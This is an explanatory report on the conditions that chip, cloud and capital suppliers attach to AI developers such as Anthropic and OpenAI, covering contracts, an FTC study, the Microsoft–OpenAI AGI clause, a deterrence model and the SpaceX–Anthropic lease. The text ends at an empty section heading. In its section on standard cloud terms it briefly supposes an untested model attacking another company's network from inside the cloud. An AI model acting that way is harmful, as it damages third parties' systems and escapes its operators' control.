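# Conditions attached to compute and capital for AI developers: when they secure compliance and when they harm competition

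## What conditions come with compute and capital, and why can suppliers set them?

In May 2026 the rocket company SpaceX rented a data centre full of AI chips to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then wrote that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract contains such a term.

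Compute is the computing power, mostly AI chips in data centres, that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Developers are the companies that train the models. Some of the best known, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, own very little compute and rent it instead, paying partly with investors' money. A supplier is anyone who provides a developer with chips, rented compute or money, and a condition is anything the developer must do, or not do, to get or keep that supply. Most conditions are ordinary commercial ones, but a few are safety conditions, which address the risks of the developer's AI through testing, security or limits on use. Safety conditions are appealing because a developer that cannot work without chips has a strong reason to accept the terms of whoever supplies them.

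### From chip designer to developer

Nvidia dominates AI chip design. By the end of 2025, its designs provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design chips, but Google and Amazon install theirs mainly in their own data centres.

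Apart from Huawei, these companies send their designs for manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that does roughly 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC buys its most complex machines, which etch the finest features onto silicon, from the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that makes them. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that TSMC packages with each processor. So a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's almost certainly still depends on TSMC.

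This stage also has few buyers. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought more than 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and the advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Epoch AI infers that memory and packaging limited AI chip production that year. The shortage has since spread to processors. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) relays a forecast from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that TSMC will fall short of demand for at least two more years.

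Most of the finished chips go to a few very large companies. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them are cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI-specific services make up only about a third of that market, so these shares are at best a rough guide to which companies could rent a developer a hundred thousand AI chips.

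OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Google and Meta also develop AI models, but they own most of the chips they use, so they are much less exposed to anyone else's conditions.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute, together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. This is some evidence that developers could find compute elsewhere, since others were using at least four fifths of it. But a good part of that capacity belongs to companies that use it for their own products, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts, and a developer would have to bid it away from them.

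### The flow of money

Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them account for 54–62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. That spending goes towards the supply chain just described, and companies in that chain provided some of the developers' money.

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in 2026. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, which has made enormous commitments to buy computing capacity. The two companies also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 11% of Anthropic's sales went through them in 2023 and 47% in 2025, and calculates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both also build rival models, so each is Anthropic's investor, supplier,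 reseller and competitor, and has many opportunities to attach conditions.

Capital currently constrains Anthropic less than compute does. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash. An investor's threat to sit out the next funding round would probably worry it less than a cloud provider's threat to cut off its servers. The investor's threat would matter more to a developer with less cash.

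### Why developers cannot easily leave

How far a developer can resist a condition depends on its outside option and its switching cost. The outside option is the best alternative it has if the deal fails. The switching cost is the money and time it would lose by moving to another supplier.

Compute is scarce, so a developer that leaves its cloud provider should not expect to find an equivalent one. *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026) reports that by July 2026 TSMC had sold out its advanced packaging through the end of the year. It also reports that Google, one of the largest owners of AI compute in the world, told Meta it could not provide all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, while Google itself was renting 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Any replacement the developer does find will cost more. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026,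 and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

The developer also cannot quickly build its own data centres. Large ones take years to complete, and electricity, land, transformers and cooling equipment are all in short supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that lost a major supplier would have to compete for whatever capacity other buyers had left over from orders placed the year before.

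Software also makes it hard to switch chips. Engineers tune a model's low-level code to a particular chip, including how it divides up the arithmetic, moves data in and out of memory, and passes results between thousands of processors. To use another kind of chip, they must rewrite and retest much of this code. Even chips from the same brand do not always work well together. The data centre that Anthropic rented contains several types of Nvidia chip, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this made it poorly suited to training SpaceX's own model, Grok, and therefore a natural choice to rent out. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes more broadly that cloud customers also adapt their data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider. The paper reviews other people's work and does not estimate the cost of switching.

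Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Because it has already done much of the work needed to switch between them, no single chip designer can use software lock-in to impose conditions on it. Anthropic is still exposed to shortages, since being able to use Google's chips helps little when Google has none to spare.

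Finally, the contract itself ties a developer to its supplier. Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure, according to a draft prospectus from September 2026 described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A developer that leaves under such terms pays for both the compute it abandoned and the replacement.

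Long commitments can bind the supplier too. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's chip leases with the chipmaker Broadcom except on a default. This matters a great deal for safety conditions, because a supplier in that position cannot threaten to end the contract over a new worry about the developer's conduct unless the contract already lists that worry as grounds for termination. By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

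### What suppliers ask for

Conditions differ, to begin with, in what they demand.

- Spending. The developer promises to buy at least a certain amount. Anthropic has such a promise with Google, and told investors that if its spending falls short, "we must pay Google the difference", as Reuters reported.
- Exclusivity. The developer promises to deal with one partner only, or not with its named rivals. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested in 2019. The two companies later loosened the arrangement, and OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon.
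- Governance rights. An investor may want votes, a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. It does not always get them: Google and Amazon hold a class of Anthropic shares that carries no votes, as thezvi explains.
- Security. The developer must keep chips, or the models it trains on them, out of the wrong hands. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so a seller's other customers must not pass them on. Some plainly do. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of that country's total compute.
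- Safety. The developer must test its models, limit their uses or avoid some kind of damage. Musk's statement about harm to humanity belongs here, although the phrase leaves open what would count as harm and who would decide.

The conditions also differ in when they apply. Some must be met before supply begins. An investor might agree to release part of its money only once the developer has reached a certain level of sales. Others apply for as long as the supply lasts, such as the requirement that Anthropic spend a minimum amount with Google. In loans and investments, a continuing promise like this is called a covenant, and breaking it gives the financier rights set out in the contract, such as early repayment. Other conditions give the supplier grounds for ending the deal, as Musk's statement would give SpaceX if it were in the contract.

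Any of the demands can take any of these forms. A supplier could insist on a safety test before it delivers the first chip, require a new test for every model, or reserve the right to leave if a model fails. The supplier has the most leverage before delivery, but a single test at that point doesn't cover the far more dangerous model the developer may train the following year. A continuing duty to test covers that later model, provided somebody checks that the developer complies. Termination is the heaviest penalty, but it is awkward to use because the supplier loses a customer.

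### Market power, and two questions about any condition

Economists would call much of the above market power, the ability to set prices or terms that competition would not allow. It is called monopoly power when a seller has it and monopsony power when a buyer does. ASML is close to a textbook monopolist because it is the only maker of its machines.

It is less clear which cloud providers can set conditions, because market share is a poor measure of bargaining power when nearly all capacity is sold. A small supplier with idle chips may be able to set its terms when a much larger one has nothing left to sell. SpaceX, for example, is not one of the five companies that own most AI compute, but it had capacity to offer because Grok was not using all of the data centre.

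The idle chips also weakened SpaceX's bargaining position, since its alternative to a deal was to leave them unused. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was providing about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. A customer that large can resist a supplier's conditions. Nvidia also has large customers, and Epoch AI notes that four or five of them bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. But size alone does not give a buyer monopsony power, because a seller can let even a large customer go when others are waiting to buy.

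A supplier can also use its strength in one product to sell another. Bundling, or tying, means supplying one thing only to customers who also accept another, or giving those customers better terms. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity worth over $20 billion. If AMD made its investment conditional on Anthropic taking the chips, that would be bundling. But it might equally have decided separately that Anthropic was a good investment and a good customer.

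Any condition raises two questions: does it change what the developer does, and does it harm anyone? The supplier's rivals may lose a customer they need, or the developer may pay far more than it would if it could leave.

A developer's dependence on its supplier lets the supplier both secure compliance and harm competition. Suppose that losing its chips would cost a developer $10 billion, and that it believes the supplier would really take them away. It will then accept almost any demand that costs it less than $10 billion. That includes a $100 million programme of safety tests, but also a $100 million mark-up, or a promise to stop buying from the supplier's competitor if keeping it costs the same amount. Anything that makes it easier to leave the supplier, such as new chip factories or software that runs on every chip, protects the developer from the mark-up but also makes it easier to refuse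 the safety tests.

Suppliers' motives can also be mixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If one of them asked Anthropic to delay a model for further testing, it might be worried about the model or have its own to launch, and the condition could be worded identically in either case.

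## What do the known compute contracts require of developers?

Developers and cloud providers rarely publish their contracts. Most of what outsiders know comes from a US regulator, which ordered five companies to hand over theirs in 2024, and from the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Press releases reveal some other terms, mostly ones that both companies were happy to announce.

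### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand documents and written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to order Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their partnership agreements, including any side letters, and what senior managers had written about exclusivity, influence and competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff reported on it in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

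The FTC staff read contracts and internal documents, so their study is much better evidence than press reports. But they had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out or anonymised a great deal. Readers often learn that "at least one" partnership has some term, but not which one. The study also contains very little about safety, though this is only weak evidence that the contracts contained little about it, because the FTC asked no questions on the subject.

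All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's own services. The staff call this circular spending. According to press reports the staff collected, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, slightly more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. One company had claimed publicly that separate teams made its investment and cloud decisions separately. Internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud provider listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One provider also noted that it was taking little risk, since it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

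Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI was already public, but the staff also found looser restrictions. More than one partnership limited the developer's freedom to share the benefits of the deal with other cloud providers. At least one required what the companies call parity, which meant the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly. In effect, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. The purpose is commercial, but a developer that wanted to test a new model on a few of its own customers first, and watch for problems, might have to offer it to the cloud provider's customers at the same time.

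The cloud providers' formal control was fairly modest. At least one partnership let a provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. When Microsoft gave up the observer's seat, a spokesperson promised regular stakeholder meetings, partly to improve collaboration on "safety and security". That promise, made to the press and not in a contract, is the closest thing to a safety term in the study.

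The providers got far more information than control. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data, and one provider saw weekly revenue trends. Some providers received details of how the developer designed and trained its models. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, which a respondent described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. A supplier would need some of the same access to check a safety condition, so developers have reason to be wary of granting it.

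In return, the developers got computing power they could hardly have found elsewhere, in some cases at discounts much larger than the providers advertise. In 2020, the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed.

### Possible harms, and two dissents

The staff listed harms that might follow from these terms, including that a provider might favour its partner and leave other developers short of compute. The study has some evidence of a shortage, since one provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. But this does not by itself show favouritism, because a provider with too few chips would have to turn some customers away even if it had no partner.

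The staff also thought spending commitments and exclusivity could make it harder for a developer to leave, on top of the technical work involved. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. The study also raises the possibility that developers accept longer commitments than they otherwise would because the provider offers capital and compute as a package. A provider could also use what it learns from its partner to build competing products, or hire away scarce engineers.

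FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but dissented from this list of harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the list speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Neither commissioner disputed what the staff had found in the contracts.

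Ferguson has a point. The staff collected nothing from rival cloud providers or from developers outside the partnerships, the companies that would suffer if the terms shut anyone out. The staff also wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. So the study is good evidence that certain terms existed in 2024, but it offers little evidence that they hurt anyone.

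Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns and also wanted to know whether contracts between cloud providers and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. This complicates any proposal to use supply contracts for safety, because a regulator could view a clause that makes a developer block certain outputs as private censorship, even if another regulator considers it a sensible precaution.

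### How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their contract

The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership has changed a lot since the FTC collected its documents. It began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply any capacity OpenAI wanted to buy (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could still sell its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, only through Microsoft's cloud.

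In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had also given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other compute purchases, while OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "capability criteria". The announcement did not explain these criteria, which might limit what OpenAI gives away for safety reasons or protect the models Microsoft sells from free competition.

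The partnership's most unusual term restricted the supplier, Microsoft. Under the "AGI clause", as it became known, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the definition as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". People could argue for years about whether a given model meets that definition, and Microsoft stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI decided that a model did.

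The October 2025 revision made the clause much less risky for Microsoft. A panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

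The two companies dropped the clause altogether in April 2026. The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon set off the new negotiations, and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over it. The terms that Microsoft then announced are the latest public version:

- Microsoft is OpenAI's "primary" cloud partner. OpenAI must launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, but can sell all of them through any cloud provider.
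- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer has exclusive rights to them.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress its technology makes. The Irish Times puts the share at 20% and reports that it includes sales on rival clouds.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models.

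"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. It is debatable whether the AGI clause was ever a safety condition, since it would have limited who could use an extremely powerful system but did not require anyone to test or secure it. Microsoft feared the clause, which gave OpenAI something valuable to trade. If a safety condition has a similarly vague trigger, the side that stands to lose from it will probably spend years trying to narrow it or buy it out.

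OpenAI is still a huge customer of Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to the end of September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Even if every dollar counted towards the $250 billion purchase, OpenAI would need more than six years at that pace to complete it. The purchase presumably still stands, since the April announcement did not mention it.

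### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity. It owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the figures from the amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before they sell shares to the US public. Anthropic filed the original with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it within days.

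Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion by then, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, or about half of what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. In the contract the FTC studied, Anthropic had promised Amazon $4 billion over five years.

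The commitment covers the kind of chip as well as the amount of money. When Anthropic announced the deal in April 2026, Amazon's chief executive described a commitment to run Claude on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, for the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) put the capacity at up to five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Customers can use Trainium only through Amazon, so code that Anthropic tunes to it is useless elsewhere. But Anthropic has not promised to use Amazon exclusively. In another announcement, it described how much Google hardware it was about to use, while calling Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

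Anthropic's total commitments are harder to establish. Anthropic left the overall figure blank in its October filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Fortune put it at $542 billion to $567 billion, according to a summary in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. About $417 billion of this was in agreements lasting between one and 20 years, and the rest was capacity Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. thezvi and Tom's Hardware each put the total at roughly $800 billion. An updated prospectus then gave $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The figures differ partly because Anthropic kept signing deals and partly because they mix fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. The three cloud minimums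 would be a little under a third of the latest total.

Tom's Hardware also estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If they did, Anthropic would still owe the minimums but would have much less money to pay them.

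The SpaceX agreement is less rigid because it has a 90-day exit. Some conditions apply to funding rather than compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's rivals, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them, according to Mint. Anthropic has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the computing equipment while other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day running of data centres. UA.News reports that one five-year lease under the programme will cost $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic will depend less on its competitors, but it will take on another large financial commitment that it cannot easily get out of.

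The Amazon contract would also make it costly for Amazon to cut Anthropic off over a safety concern the contract does not list. Amazon would probably be in breach, so Anthropic could cancel and owe nothing more.

### Standard cloud terms

Cloud providers do set rules of conduct in the standard terms that ordinary customers accept when they open an account. Amazon's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to break the law, encourage violence or terrorism, or attack other people's computers, among other things. Its standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately upon notice if it decides the customer's activity poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. The customer still owes charges that build up during the suspension. Google's standard terms are similar, though Google normally asks the customer to correct a violation first.

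Amazon used this power in January 2021, when it suspended the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks.

Providers wrote these rules with websites, spam and hacking in mind, and the rules fit AI development badly. A developer that trained a dangerous model without any safety testing might not break any of them. If the model then attacked another company's network from inside the cloud, the developer would probably be in violation, but the damage would already have begun. The rules give a provider a reason to act after some kinds of harm, but they do not require the developer to look for problems beforehand.

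Contracts often also cover changes of ownership. A change-of-control clause typically lets one party end the contract, or at least requires notice, when someone buys the other. Amazon's standard agreement similarly stops a customer from transferring its contract to another company without Amazon's consent. A supplier could use such a clause to avoid supplying a careless company that buys a careful developer, or to make the developer less attractive to a rival cloud provider. This is a realistic concern, since FTC staff found that some of the companies had considered a cloud provider buying its partner outright.

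Customers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, which can replace any of these standard terms. Mint's account of the Amazon contract does not mention a right to suspend service. If Amazon kept that right, it has much more leverage than cancellation would give it, because a justified suspension would not be a breach by Amazon. Anthropic might then lose access to its servers and still owe the minimum payment.

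### How many of the terms concern safety?

The table counts the main terms described above that apply to particular partnerships. It leaves out the conditions on funding. It also leaves out the standard terms, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have negotiated different ones.

| Contracts | Commercial and governance terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, after the April 2026 revision | 4: the $250 billion Azure purchase; launching on Azure first; Microsoft's licence through 2032; the revenue share through 2030 | Possibly 1: "safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models developed after AGI |
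| Anthropic with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 4: a minimum spend with each of the three; running Claude on Trainium for a decade | 0 |
| Terms in the FTC study, partnership not named | 5: parity between the partner's cloud and direct sales; limits on sharing benefits with other clouds; consultation with executives; advance notice of decisions; sharing financial data | 0 |

The table lists 13 commercial or governance terms and at most one about safety. The possible safety term binds Microsoft rather than OpenAI, and it may no longer exist, since Microsoft did not mention it in its April 2026 announcement. The exact count matters little, because several terms could reasonably be split or merged, and some in the last row may be earlier versions of those in the first two. But any sensible count would find far more commercial or governance terms than safety terms.

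The count could still miss safety terms. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a $110 billion minimum matters to them far more than a duty to test a model before release. Companies can also black out confidential details in the contracts they file.

The prospectus describes a safety duty that Anthropic imposed on itself. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot use a shareholder vote to enforce that purpose.

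## When does the threat of losing compute make a developer comply?

The known contracts contain almost no safety terms. If a supplier did insist on one and threatened to withdraw the developer's compute over a breach, the developer would weigh what it could gain from the breach against the extra risk of losing that compute. Some threats add very little to that risk, even though they are frightening.

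### The developer's calculation

Say the supplier requires two months of testing before each new model's release, and the developer is tempted to skip the tests and beat its competitors to market. If it does, the supplier may withdraw, and the expected cost is the probability of withdrawal multiplied by the loss. But compliance does not remove the risk completely, since suppliers also leave for reasons of their own, such as wanting the chips back. The developer should therefore count only the risk that the breach adds. It complies when:

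(probability of withdrawal after a breach − probability of withdrawal despite compliance) × loss from withdrawal ≥ gain from the breach

In a hypothetical example, losing the compute would cost the developer $4 billion, and the supplier would withdraw it with a probability of 30% after a breach and 2% otherwise. A breach therefore raises the risk of losing the compute by 28 percentage points, which costs the developer $1.12 billion on average. The developer will run the required tests unless skipping them is worth more than that.

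An unpredictable supplier gives a developer less reason to comply, even though the developer is at greater risk of losing its compute. Suppose the supplier has a 20% chance of leaving even a developer that has complied fully. If the chance after a breach is still 30%, the breach adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, and the threat deters only breaches worth up to $0.4 billion.

The 30% is the product of the chances that the supplier finds out about the breach, decides that it was one, and then acts. If these are 75%, 80% and 50%, the result is 30%. Rarely finding out about breaches therefore weakens the threat as much as rarely acting on them.

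The formula assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A developer that would go bankrupt without its servers will probably be more careful than the formula predicts, while one already close to bankruptcy may be less careful because it has little left to lose. Developers also have other reasons to test their models, including lawsuits, customers and their staff's beliefs. In the formula, these reduce the gain from a breach. If they make the gain negative, the developer would comply even without the supplier's threat.

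### What weakens the threat

The table changes the example in four ways. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Probability of withdrawal after a breach | Probability of withdrawal despite compliance | Loss from withdrawal | Largest breach deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule, reliable supplier | 30% | 2% | $4 billion | $1.12 billion |
| Vague rule | 22% | 10% | $4 billion | $0.48 billion |
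| Supplier may well leave anyway | 30% | 20% | $4 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Another supplier has spare chips | 30% | 2% | $1 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Supplier badly needs the revenue | 5% | 2% | $4 billion | $0.12 billion |

When a rule is vague, the supplier lets some real breaches pass because it cannot be sure they count, and it punishes some conduct that the developer reasonably thought was acceptable. Both mistakes shrink the difference between the developer's probability of losing compute if it breaches the rule and its probability if it complies.

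In the table's treatment of arbitrary withdrawal, the total risk after a breach stays at 30%, but the supplier's private reasons for leaving might add to the risk from its reaction to a breach. If the supplier has an unrelated 18% chance of needing the chips itself, a compliant developer faces a total risk of about 20% and a non-compliant one about 43%, so the threat still deters breaches worth up to about $0.9 billion. Arbitrariness weakens deterrence most when the supplier would use a breach mainly as an excuse to leave when it was already likely to do so.

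A developer that expects to lose its compute whether or not it complies will look for other suppliers. Each one it finds reduces the harm it would suffer from losing its current supplier, so the threat gradually weakens. Suppliers could prevent this by agreeing not to take on each other's rejected customers, but competition law restricts such agreements.

### Whether the supplier would act

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. Many threats to withdraw compute are not credible, because the developer may already have released the model by the time the supplier discovers a breach. If the supplier then cut off the servers, it would lose a customer without undoing the release.

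A supplier might still act because it wants other developers it supplies to see that it enforces its conditions, because it fears that a court or the public will hold it partly responsible for the next accident, or because it cares about the harm. If other customers are waiting for compute, it also loses little revenue by acting.

Smaller penalties can be more credible. In the last row of the table, the supplier needs the developer's money so much that it would withdraw service after only 5% of breaches. Suppose it could instead suspend a small part of the service, costing the developer $0.5 billion, and would do so after 60% of breaches and 2% of the time when there was no breach. This would deter breaches worth up to $0.29 billion to the developer, more than twice as much as the threat of complete withdrawal. A contract that allows only complete termination may therefore give the supplier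 less influence than one with a range of modest penalties.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreement

The best-known threat to withdraw compute over safety is Musk's statement about Anthropic in May 2026. Musk had called the company "evil" three months earlier, but by May Anthropic urgently needed chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annual rate of eightyfold. Customers were complaining about limits on how much they could use Claude.

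SpaceX, by contrast, had reportedly used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Engineers had also faced delays in connecting the site to two others more than ten miles away, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and analysts told Roytburg that a famous AI customer would help it convince investors that it had a real cloud business.

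The companies announced on 6 May that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote on X that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the previous week and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as then saying that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to ensure their AI was good for humanity. SpaceX also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

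The condition about "taking the right steps" concerns precautions, so a developer could break it without hurting anyone. The condition about "actions that harm humanity" concerns results, so a developer that skipped all its tests but caused no harm would not have broken it. The wording also seems to cover what Claude does by itself, but perhaps not what a criminal does with Claude's help. Musk did not give examples, name anyone who would judge compliance, or offer Anthropic time to fix a problem. Willison presumed that Musk would decide personally, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

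The contract may well contain none of this. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention a right to reclaim the compute. Two weeks later, SpaceX described the agreements in the prospectus for its share sale. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage gives no other ground for ending them, which is some evidence against a separate harm clause, though a short summary could easily leave one out.

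Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the deal's value over its full three years. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) that the prospectus terms guaranteed at most about $3.8 billion of that, or three months at the full price.

On 28 May Musk described the deal differently, writing that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease, after which either side could give 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he added, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight.

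Within a month, the public had two accounts of when SpaceX might take the chips back, one based on harm to humanity and the other on SpaceX's own needs. The accounts also differed on how much warning Anthropic would get. The prospectus implied three months from signing, while Musk's words, read literally, implied at least nine. IBTimes UK later described an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice, or six months in all. Neither company filed a clarification, according to a July instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. On 29 May, Securities and Exchange Commission staff had asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the agreement itself, which would have answered most of these questions.

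### How the deal has grown, and whether SpaceX has used the threat

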